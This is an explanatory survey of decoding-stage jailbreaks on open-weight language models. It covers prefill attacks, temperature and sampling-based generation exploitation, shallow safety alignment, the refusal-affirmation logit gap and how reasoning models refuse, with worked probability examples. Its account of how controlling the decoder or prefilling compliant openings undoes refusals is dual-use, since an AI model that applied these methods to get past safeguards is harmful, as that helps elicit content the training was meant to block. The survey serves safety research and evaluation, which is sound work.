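# Decoding manipulation and logit-steering attacks on open-weight language models

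## How does a language model choose each word, and who controls that choice?

Decoding manipulation is a family of attacks on the last step of text generation, when a program turns a language model's scores into words. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a score to every word or word piece that could come next. A separate, much simpler program, the decoder, picks one, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network for another round of scores. Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal reaches the user only if the decoder picks its words, and someone who controls the decoder can make it pick others. Logit steering, the more elaborate branch of these attacks, alters the scores before the decoder picks, often by mixing in scores from other models.

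The attacks matter most for open-weight models because anyone can download the weights (the numbers set during training) and run the model, including its decoder, on their own machine.

### From scores to a word

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and gives each one an ID number. In an example from *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025), the IDs for the fragment "Paris is the city" go into the model, the model produces a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The raw score is called a logit, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines as the unnormalised score for one vocabulary token. Logits can be negative and need not add up to a particular total, and only the differences between them affect the probabilities.

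Softmax, with the temperature setting included, is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution in favour of the leading tokens, while a temperature above 1 flattens it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the two limits: as $T$ approaches zero the decoder always takes the top token, and as $T$ grows without bound every token becomes equally likely.

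There are several ways to choose one token from these probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the choice to throwing a dart at a line of unit length, cut into pieces as long as each token's probability. Plain sampling throws the dart, while greedy decoding always takes the longest piece. Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw. Truncation removes the shortest pieces and stretches the rest to fill the line. Its two common forms are top-k, which keeps a fixed number $k$ of the most probable tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The top-p set grows when probability is spread over many tokens and shrinks when one token dominates.

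Decoders truncate the distribution to improve the quality of the prose. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after testing decoders on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Decoders that searched for the most probable text got stuck in loops, and plain sampling produced nonsense. They attributed the nonsense to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get picked far too often.

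Suppose a model receives a harmful request and has only two candidates for the first token of its answer. The token that begins a refusal has a logit of 6, and the token that begins a compliant answer has a logit of 2.

| Temperature | Probability of the refusal | Probability of the compliant opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The compliant opening is about 350 times more likely in the last row than in the first, although the model and its logits of 6 and 2 are the same. Greedy decoding would return the refusal in every row.

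Temperature also affects which tokens truncation removes. With top-p set to 0.95 and the temperature at 1, the refusal token alone has a probability of 0.982, so the decoder discards the compliant token. At temperature 2, the refusal token has a probability of only 0.88, so the decoder keeps the compliant token, which has a 12% chance of being picked. This assumes that the decoder applies temperature before truncation, which is the usual order. In a real vocabulary, a high temperature also raises the probability of thousands of irrelevant tokens, so operators almost always pair temperature with some truncation.

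One more piece of arithmetic explains why the first token deserves so much attention. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, write the probability of a whole text as a product,

$$P(w_{1:T} \mid W_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, W_0)$$

where $W_0$ is the prompt, $w_t$ is the token at step $t$, and $T$ is here the length of the text. Every factor depends on all the tokens before it. An unusual pick at the first step therefore shifts the logits at the second step and at every later one, and an ordinary decoder never goes back to revise it.

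### Where the refusal comes from

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a harmful question, it might answer or continue with similar questions, as a web page would. An aligned model is a base model that developers have trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this further training, describes the early standard recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Developers first instruction-tune the base model on roughly ten thousand example answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers earn a high reward. Later recipes have many more stages, and the instruction-tuning stage of one open recipe, Tülu 3, uses about a million examples.

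Refusals can enter at the first of these stages. Developers mix ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts that they have paired with safe refusals, and train on the lot. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the example answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives it. Lowering the loss means raising the probability of each token in the example answer. It does not take many examples: citing Bianchi and colleagues (2023), the paper puts it at about 5% refusal pairs for safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts.

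The reward stage brings in a quantity that turns up throughout research on these attacks. Developers do not want the model to chase reward into strange territory, so they subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

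$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $P$ puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under $Q$. If $P$ is the two-token model at temperature 1 and $Q$ is an unsafe model with the logits swapped, so that the compliant token has a logit of 6, the divergence is 0.982 × 4 − 0.018 × 4, or about 3.9. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison between real safe and unsafe models, one token position at a time.

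Two things follow for an attacker. The penalty holds the aligned model fairly close to the model it started from, so there is no strong reason to expect this training to erase what the earlier model could write. And softmax never outputs exactly zero. Training can push the logit of a compliant opening far below that of a refusal, but as long as the logit is finite the token keeps some probability, and a decoder can still select it. (How much the training changes beyond the first few tokens is a further matter; researchers call the worrying case shallow alignment.)

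A chat looks to its user like separate messages, but the model receives one long sequence of tokens. A chat template joins the messages and adds special marker tokens to show whose turn it is. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the next token the decoder picks is the first token of the answer, which is where a refusal starts. Nothing in the network enforces that boundary. Whoever assembles the sequence can place text, called a prefill, after the last marker, and the model will continue from it as though it had produced that text itself.

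### Who holds the decoder

The person running an open-weight model on a local machine controls all of this. They can read every logit, set any temperature, ban or force any token, write the start of the answer, and combine the scores with those of a second model. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) add in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that a local user can switch off any filter that came with the model. Companies that keep their weights private can filter inputs and outputs, but an open-weight model's safeguards come mainly from its training. Much of this control is ordinary software with everyday uses. For example, developers routinely have a decoder forbid every token that would break a data format.

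Hosted services give users less control, and how much varies. According to its *Chat Completions API* documentation, the Chinese developer DeepSeek lets users of its paid service set a temperature between 0 and 2, but the setting has no effect in the model's default "thinking" mode. The rules for top-p differ between the two models on offer, and in some modes the service ignores the user's value. Users of such a service can change the setting from the two-token example within limits, but they cannot rewrite scores, and the company can still cut off an answer with its content filter.

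Some services go further and show token probabilities or accept prefills. DeepSeek does both. It returns log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, and a beta option makes the answer begin with text that the user supplies. A user can work out the gap between two tokens' hidden logits from their probabilities. In the two-token example, log(0.982) − log(0.018) is 4, the same as the gap between the logits. Zhao and colleagues argue that their attack could therefore work on closed models that expose some of their scores, but they left testing this to future work. A user who can see the leading candidates and also set the text that the model continues from has a slow substitute for controlling the decoder, though the content filter still applies.

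Other large providers have been removing these controls. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that the company extended prefills to requests with tools in January 2025, then dropped prefill support with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from their requests unless they have turned off the model's reasoning, which is not possible on GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model listed. These changes reduce what an outsider can manipulate, but calling them a defence would be a guess, because neither company gives safety as the reason in these documents, which read as compatibility notes for programmers.

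Restrictions on a hosted model don't protect a downloaded copy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI locks temperature and top-p on at least one model it hosts through its Kimi service. But it has also released the weights of Kimi-K2-Thinking, which Struppek and colleagues attacked with their own prefills.

### How these attacks differ from other jailbreaks

A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to answer a request that its training should make it refuse. The best-known jailbreaks rewrite the prompt using role-play, disguise, or strings of characters found by computer search. They don't change the model or the decoder, so they can work through any chat window. An attacker who has the weights can also change them. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning (further training) on 100 harmful examples can almost destroy a model's safety training, which makes fine-tuning the obvious alternative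 to the attacks described here. Decoding attacks change what happens to the logits after the model computes them, and leave the request and the weights unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues also estimate the least computation each approach needs, counting forward passes (one run of the network to get scores) and backward passes (the heavier calculation used in training). Searching for an adversarial prompt takes on the order of a thousand forward passes and a hundred backward passes. Fine-tuning also takes about a hundred backward passes. Trying out decoder settings takes around ten forward passes and no backward passes, so the attacker needs only hardware that can run the model.

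The attack categories overlap somewhat. In the same comparison, the attacker who tries out decoder settings can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, so the success rate of that kind of attack may reflect both changes.

This line of work began in 2023 with models such as Llama 2, which Meta released that year. Huang and colleagues searched over decoder settings, Zhang and colleagues forced chosen tokens at chosen positions, and Vega and colleagues showed that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models. Zhao and colleagues then tested their own method on Llama 2 and several other models from the same period. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so these results are dated. Struppek and colleagues provide more recent results for 50 models from six providers, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

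### Counting a success

Studies usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it is judged to have worked. Studies produce hundreds or thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so a second language model, called a judge model, evaluates most of them. It reads each request and answer and decides whether the answer is harmful or useful to an attacker.

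Struppek and colleagues used two judges. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rates how much an answer would help someone do harm on a scale from 0 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Qwen3Guard gives only a yes or a no. An attack counted as a success at 0.8 or above, and the headline figures use the lower of the two judges' scores. Neither judge received the prefill, the opening words written by the attacker, so those words could not affect the scores.

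The number of tries matters just as much. Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of prefill with five variants of each. They report the success rate of the best single kind and the share of requests answered in at least one of the 115 attempts, which is always at least as high. They also sent each request 115 times with no prefill, because repetition alone can produce compliance. In the two-token model at temperature 1, the chance of a compliant opening is 1.8% on one try, but the chance of at least one is about 9% over five independent tries and about 88% over 115. Real models can behave this way too. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests when they were repeated without any change to its decoding.

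## Why can changing the first few words undo a refusal?

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely while leaving the model able to write it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that developers' training mostly has this effect, changing the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer and leaving those of later tokens close to the base model's. They called this shallow safety alignment.

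### The probability argument

The argument rests on the rule that the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer to it, $h_1$ the first token of that answer and $h_{>1}$ everything after. Then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Qi and colleagues consider an extreme case in which training drives the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one. The product is zero, so the model never gives the answer in an ordinary test. But if an attacker supplies $h_1$, only the second factor matters, and the model always completes the answer.

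The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Suppose a base model opens compliantly 70% of the time, and 90% of its compliant openings lead to a harmful answer.

| Model | Chance of a compliant opening | Chance of harm after such an opening | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Shallow alignment | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Deep alignment | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

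Both aligned models give fewer than one harmful answer in a thousand when a tester only sends requests, so the tester would call both safe. When an attacker picks the first token, the shallow model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time and the deep one 5% of the time.

### The evidence from 2024

Qi and colleagues tested versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with about seven billion parameters. They used 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The refusals were formulaic. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned Llama, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

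They then took base models, which had not gone through safety training, and wrote the start of a refusal for them. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without this opening, 14.4% when its answer began with "I apologize", and 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models learn to predict ordinary text, in which a sentence that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

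So there is a shortcut: training that does nothing except promote a refusal opening would get most of the measured safety. Whether developers' training had taken it was a separate matter, and to check, the researchers needed text in which the refusal had already failed. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the same 330 instructions. They fed each answer to an aligned model and to its base model, and at every position $k$ computed the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

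$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big)$$

In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model's predictions were close to those of a model without safety training. Consistent with this, prefilling more of a harmful answer raised the aligned models' rate of harmful responses from near zero to over 50%.

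Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a different pair of models. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with a copy they had fine-tuned until it answered over 95% of malicious questions. Averaged over 500 samples, the KL divergence between the two models fell as the answer got longer. The models also shared more than half of their ten most likely next tokens, and the overlap increased with length. The unsafe model's most likely tokens are therefore often already near the top of the safe model's ranking, where anyone who controls the decoder can select them.

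Zhao and colleagues also found that a safe 13-billion-parameter Llama diverged further from the unsafe 7-billion-parameter model than the safe 7-billion-parameter model did, and took this as a sign that the larger model was more resistant. That inference is weak, because models of different sizes would differ somewhat even without safety training.

If the thesis is right, several attacks that look unrelated work for the same reason. Raising the temperature makes sampling more likely to miss the refusal token, and a prefill skips that token altogether. The strings that attackers find by computer search usually work by making a compliant opening more likely when they are added to the prompt. Qi and colleagues include fine-tuning because it also changes the first few tokens most.

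### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to what the model sees in training. In the supervised stage it imitates example answers, and people who write refusals don't write half of a harmful answer first and then change course. In the reinforcement learning stage the reward depends on answers that the model itself generates. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening. With the 0.001 from the table, ten thousand sampled answers would contain about ten compliant openings, so the reward has very little chance to penalise what comes after one. Neither stage gives the model practice at stopping a harmful answer already in progress. (Qi and colleagues' proposed remedy was to add such examples to the training data.)

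Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the size of the training signal. With the standard training loss, the push on a target token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push on that word is 0.95. Once "I cannot" is in place, the base model might give the next word of the refusal a probability of 0.9, and the push drops to 0.1. Training therefore pushes hardest on the opening, even though the example contains the whole refusal.

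Their theorem shows that if the base model gives every later token of the training answer a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradients at those positions are at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, and for small enough training steps the later predictions stay close to the base model's. Real models don't meet that condition. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on refusals and on harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 1, so the bound no longer restricts anything. They reasonably present the measurement as a softer version of their assumption, and the theorem is best read as an idealised account of the tendency of training to change later predictions less than the opening.

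The measurement also suggests that some of the fall in divergence in the 2024 KL curves probably has nothing to do with safety training. If the next token gets easier to predict as any answer proceeds, the predictions of two related models will become more similar, whatever their safety training. This doesn't affect the prefill results, which are direct counts of harmful answers.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different account of the training signal. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. Under both accounts, updates are strong at the start of an answer and weak later.

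Lyu and colleagues argue that if the problem is that a model tends to continue whatever text it has in front of it, the start of the answer is only the most convenient place to interfere. They let a refusal run for a random number of tokens and then inserted a short harmful passage. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continued from the harmful passage more than 75% of the time. A model can thus switch even after a long refusal, so "a few tokens deep" mainly describes where training acted, and an attacker can also interfere later in the answer.

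### The refusal-affirmation logit gap

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, a paper since accepted at the NeurIPS 2026 conference, reduce the safety margin at the first token to one number. They compile a list of tokens that typically open refusals and a list that typically open compliant answers. They run the model once on a harmful prompt, take the highest logit in each list, and subtract:

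$$\Delta_0 = \ell_{\text{refusal}} - \ell_{\text{affirm}}$$

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so at temperature 1 a gap of $\Delta_0$ makes the leading refusal token $e^{\Delta_0}$ times as likely as the leading compliant one. In the two-token example, with logits of 6 and 2, the gap is 4 and the refusal token is about 55 times as likely. At temperature $T$ the ratio is $e^{\Delta_0/T}$.

Li and Liu measured the gap on 520 harmful prompts in the base and aligned versions of small models from three families, using the same chat template for both. The odds in the last column are calculated from their medians.

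| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, aligned | Odds of refusal token against compliant token, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | about 4.5 to 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | about 330,000 to 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | about 2.7 million to 1 |

The aligned version had the wider gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of the prompts, depending on the model family. The size of the gap also limits what a decoder setting can do alone. For the median Llama prompt, doubling the temperature cuts the odds in favor of refusal from 330,000 to 1 to about 570 to 1, so refusal is still far more likely.

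Li and Liu use the gap mainly to find suffixes that close it when added to a prompt. The suffixes that left the smallest gap tended to succeed most often. This result is partly circular, because they searched for suffixes that close the gap, but they saw the same relationship with random suffixes and simple affirmative ones, which nobody had chosen for that purpose.

The gap has clear limits as a safety measure. It covers only the first token, which is the right position for most prompts. When the decoder always took the top token, the first token was on the refusal list for 92.1% to 98.8% of prompts. Most of the other responses opened with a longer preamble, which the measure misses. The gap's scale also depends on how a model's tokenizer splits words and on the choice of lists, so Li and Liu warn against comparing gaps between model families. Their results support this warning. Llama-3.2-1B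 has a far wider median gap than Qwen2.5-0.5B, yet a set of eight suffixes got answers to 91.4% of the prompts from the former and 95.2% from the latter. They also report that the gap is largest in Qwen models and smallest in Llama models, the reverse of the order in the table.

The more basic limit is that the gap doesn't measure how far past the first token the model's safety behavior extends. In Qi and colleagues' extreme case, the first compliant token has a probability of zero, so the gap is infinite, yet the model still completes any harmful answer that someone else begins. With a wide gap, an ordinary decoder will rarely pick a compliant first token, but an attacker who controls the decoder can easily force one.

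### Do reasoning models fit the thesis?

All of this concerns models that start their answer immediately. Many recent models are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the answer. Their first token begins that chain of thought, where a refusal would be out of place. If shallow alignment were only a habit of opening with "I cannot", reasoning models might no longer have it.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied when it becomes fixed whether a model will refuse, using four open-weight reasoning models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains for the same prompt, so the chain of thought affects whether the model refuses. They then took 32 prompts per model on which different chains led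 to different outcomes, cut the chains off after each sentence, and let the model continue. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1, the first sentence or so often fixed the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome settled more gradually.

One test kept the request fixed and changed only the first sentence of the distilled model's chain of thought. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 15 runs each. A few words can therefore still determine whether this model complies, but they now come at the start of the chain of thought instead of the start of the answer.

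Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, place the turning point even earlier. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using only the model's internal state at the first thinking token. On four reasoning models it reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing. A second classifier that saw only the word at that position did little better than guessing. After the first 20% of the thinking, resampling the rest rarely changed the outcome, and turning thinking off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts.

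The two studies seem to conflict over how much the chain of thought matters because they measure different things. A classifier can rank thousands of prompts well and still fail on the borderline ones, which are the ones Yamaguchi and colleagues picked out. Being able to predict an outcome also doesn't mean it is fixed. Ri and colleagues show that the prompt usually leaves the model leaning one way, but the swapped opening sentences show that text can override that leaning. A fifth of a chain of thought can run to hundreds of tokens, which is early but much deeper than the handful of tokens in the 2024 thesis.

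Refusal can also weaken at the end of the chain of thought. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked an internal refusal score, again from a simple classifier, as models reasoned. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score stayed high during the thinking and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3's thinking version, had little or no such drop. The classifier learned from refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary chat, so a high score may partly reflect a harmful topic rather than a coming refusal. But the drop had practical consequences. When the researchers disabled the 3% of attention heads (components that move information between positions) that most suppressed the score, attack success rates fell below 10%.

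Three studies from 2026 measured KL divergence again and got different results for where it is concentrated. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a curve much like the one from 2024. On 500 harmful examples with the reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B, the divergence peaked within the first ten tokens of the response and decayed after the thirtieth. However, the study compared the model with a copy of itself that had a safety instruction in its prompt. The curve therefore shows where that instruction changes the output, which may not be where the developer's training changed it.

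In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately moved the peak in divergence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, write an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, and faded during the reply. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe. The decision is still a short stretch of text that controls the reply, and anyone who runs the decoder can overwrite it.

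The strongest counterexample is *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to reward safe reasoning as well as safe answers. The trained models' KL divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout the output on safety data, but stayed low on general data. This suggests that training can affect more than the opening words. It doesn't show that the models would recover from a harmful start, because KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed but not in what direction. A model that had learned a new format for its reasoning would also diverge throughout.

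None of these three compared a released reasoning model with its own base model, as Qi and colleagues did for Llama 2 and Gemma. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports evidence from selected models that is consistent with the wider idea that training after the base stage changes refusals more readily than knowledge, but no evidence that such training affects only style.

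## Do temperature and other sampling settings weaken refusals?

If safety training leaves a harmful answer unlikely but still possible, the simplest attack is to keep sampling until the model produces one. In the generation exploitation attack (Huang et al., 2023), the attacker sends the harmful request unchanged, generates many answers under different temperature, top-k and top-p values, and uses a judge model to look for at least one harmful answer. Generating more answers raises the chance of getting a harmful one at any setting, and changing the settings can raise the chance on each try.

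### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

Suppose each sampled answer to a request is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ answers is harmful is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose each sample has the same probability $p$ of getting past the refusal. If $p$ is 2%, the chance that at least one of 50 samples succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. If $p$ is 0.2%, the chance is about 10%. An attacker who wants a 95% chance needs roughly $3/p$ tries, which is 150 at a rate of 2% and 1,500 at 0.2%.

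Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, re-ran generation exploitation on five open-weight models with six to eight billion parameters. They asked each model 160 forbidden questions, generated 50 answers to each under 50 decoder configurations, and counted the attack as successful on a question if GPT-4 judged any of the 50 answers harmful. For comparison, they asked each question once and took the most likely answer.

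| Model | Success with one answer | Success with any of 50 answers | Implied chance per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 95% | 4.4% |
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 80% | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 72% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 | 39% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 44% | 0.2% |

The last column is a rough estimate, worked backwards from the formula, of the chance of a harmful answer on each later try. It assumes this chance was the same for every question the model refused at first. Real questions differ a lot, so the column is only a guide to scale. By this estimate, a chance of about 2% per try is enough to take Llama 2 from 31% to 72%.

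The one-answer rates are high because the questions include topics, such as political activities, that most models discuss freely. Across the eight models in the study, including three closed ones, the average rate without any attack was 86% for political activities and 8% for terrorist content.

The attack did much less to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 than to the older models. The gain for Llama 3.1 is five points, and Chu and colleagues report a spread of ±4 points around each of the two figures, so the gain may be noise. The attack is still fast, taking an average of 341 minutes for the whole question set, compared with 2,162 for GCG, a well-known method that searches for an adversarial suffix.

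### What the setting itself adds

In this attack, temperature affects both how likely each answer is to be harmful and how much the answers differ. At a temperature of zero, 50 tries return the same answer, so repeating the prompt doesn't help.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 100 requests from Huang and colleagues' MaliciousInstruct set and estimated the chance that a single answer to each would be harmful. As the temperature rose, the average chance stayed mostly flat and climbed only at the highest temperatures, but the chances varied much more between requests.

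Moderate temperatures can greatly help an attacker who samples many answers per request, without making a typical answer any more harmful. Suppose an attacker sends 100 requests and the average success rate is 2% per answer. At a low temperature, the model might always comply with two of the requests and never with the other 98, so 50 tries per request would still succeed on only two. At a higher temperature, it might comply with every request 2% of the time, and 50 tries per request would succeed on about 64.

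This makes the usual comparison misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to a drug trial that compares the two-year survival rate under one treatment with the three-year rate under another. The table above has the same problem, because one column gives the model one chance to fail and the next gives it 50. A fair test would compare 50 answers from varied settings with 50 from one fixed setting.

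The measured success rate also depends on who picks out the harmful answer. An attacker with 50 answers has to recognise the good one. Chouldechova and colleagues counted successes in two ways. In one, the final judge read all the answers. In the other, a separate scorer, standing in for the attacker, chose one answer and the judge read only that. The first method always gives a figure at least as high as the second, because it counts answers the attacker might have missed.

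Zhao and colleagues re-ran the attack on the larger Llama 2 chat models, using AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Without an attack, the success rate was 1.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. They then varied one kind of setting at a time and reported the best result for each.

| Setting varied | Llama2-13B | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 94.0% | 80.3% |
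| Top-k | 95.9% | 61.9% |
| Top-p | 94.8% | 61.3% |

These increases are very large, but they overstate what the attacker gets. Each figure is the maximum over several settings, so some of the gain comes from selection. The success measure, taken from earlier work on adversarial suffixes, is based on the absence of stock refusal phrases, so an answer can count as a success merely because it lacks an apology. The best top-k setting raised the larger model's success rate from 0.2% to 61.9%, but raised its harm score, as judged by GPT-4, only from 1.00 to 1.13. Many of the answers counted as successes were probably of little use to an attacker.

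Zhao and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues reported no success when the system prompt was kept. The attack on Llama 2 therefore depended on removing the system prompt as well as changing the decoding settings. Someone running the model locally can do both, but a user of a hosted service that fixes its own system prompt can't remove it.

That result fits the logit gap from the previous section. If the two leading tokens were the only candidates, 50 tries at temperature 2 would have only about an 8% chance of producing at least one compliant opening for Li and Liu's median prompt on Llama-3.2-1B. A safety-minded system prompt probably widens the gap, which could easily make a compliant opening too rare to find by resampling.

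### Newer measurements of temperature

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sampling settings on two reasoning models they had trained to refuse harmful requests. Their training method, PreSafe, teaches a model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts its chain of thought. They varied temperature, top-p and top-k separately on two sets of harmful prompts, StrongReject and the harder WildJailbreak.

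Attack success rose with all three settings. Temperature mattered most, and on WildJailbreak the rate climbed sharply above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects. The researchers' main results come from a temperature of 0.6, where PreSafe models gave harmful answers to between 14.0% and 24.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 51.2% to 64.4% for the same models before the training. An operator who turned the temperature up would lose some of that improvement. (The authors of a proposed decoder, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), set out to protect refusals at high temperatures for the same reason.)

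The two-token example is similar. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 increases the probability of the compliant opening about fourteenfold, from 0.13% to 1.8%.

Temperature can also make an attack on the prompt more effective. One such attack, LAA, combines a prompt template with a suffix found by random search. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that LAA's success rate on a model in its ordinary state rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. The adversarial prompt may make refusal less likely but still the most likely response, so that sampling sometimes produces a compliant one instead.

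*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) compares temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 and finds that attack success rates rose for most models, but by very different amounts. Some models lost much of their safety under sampling, while others stayed stable. A model's result at one temperature is therefore a poor guide to its result at another.

### The jailbreak oracle

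Sampling is slow to find rare answers, so Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, replaced it with a search. They define a "jailbreak oracle" as a procedure that takes a model, a prompt, a decoder setting and a judge, and determines whether any sufficiently likely answer is harmful.

"Sufficiently likely" needs a definition, because the probability of any exact text shrinks with every added token and a fixed cut-off would rule out all long answers. Lin and colleagues use a threshold that shrinks with length,

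$$\tau(n) = \epsilon \cdot \mathcal{L}_n$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of a typical answer, which they estimate from harmless prompts, and $\epsilon$ is a number the tester chooses. The oracle looks for an answer $\hat{r}$ that the judge calls harmful and whose probability is at least $\tau(|\hat{r}|)$. If it finds one, it returns that answer as proof.

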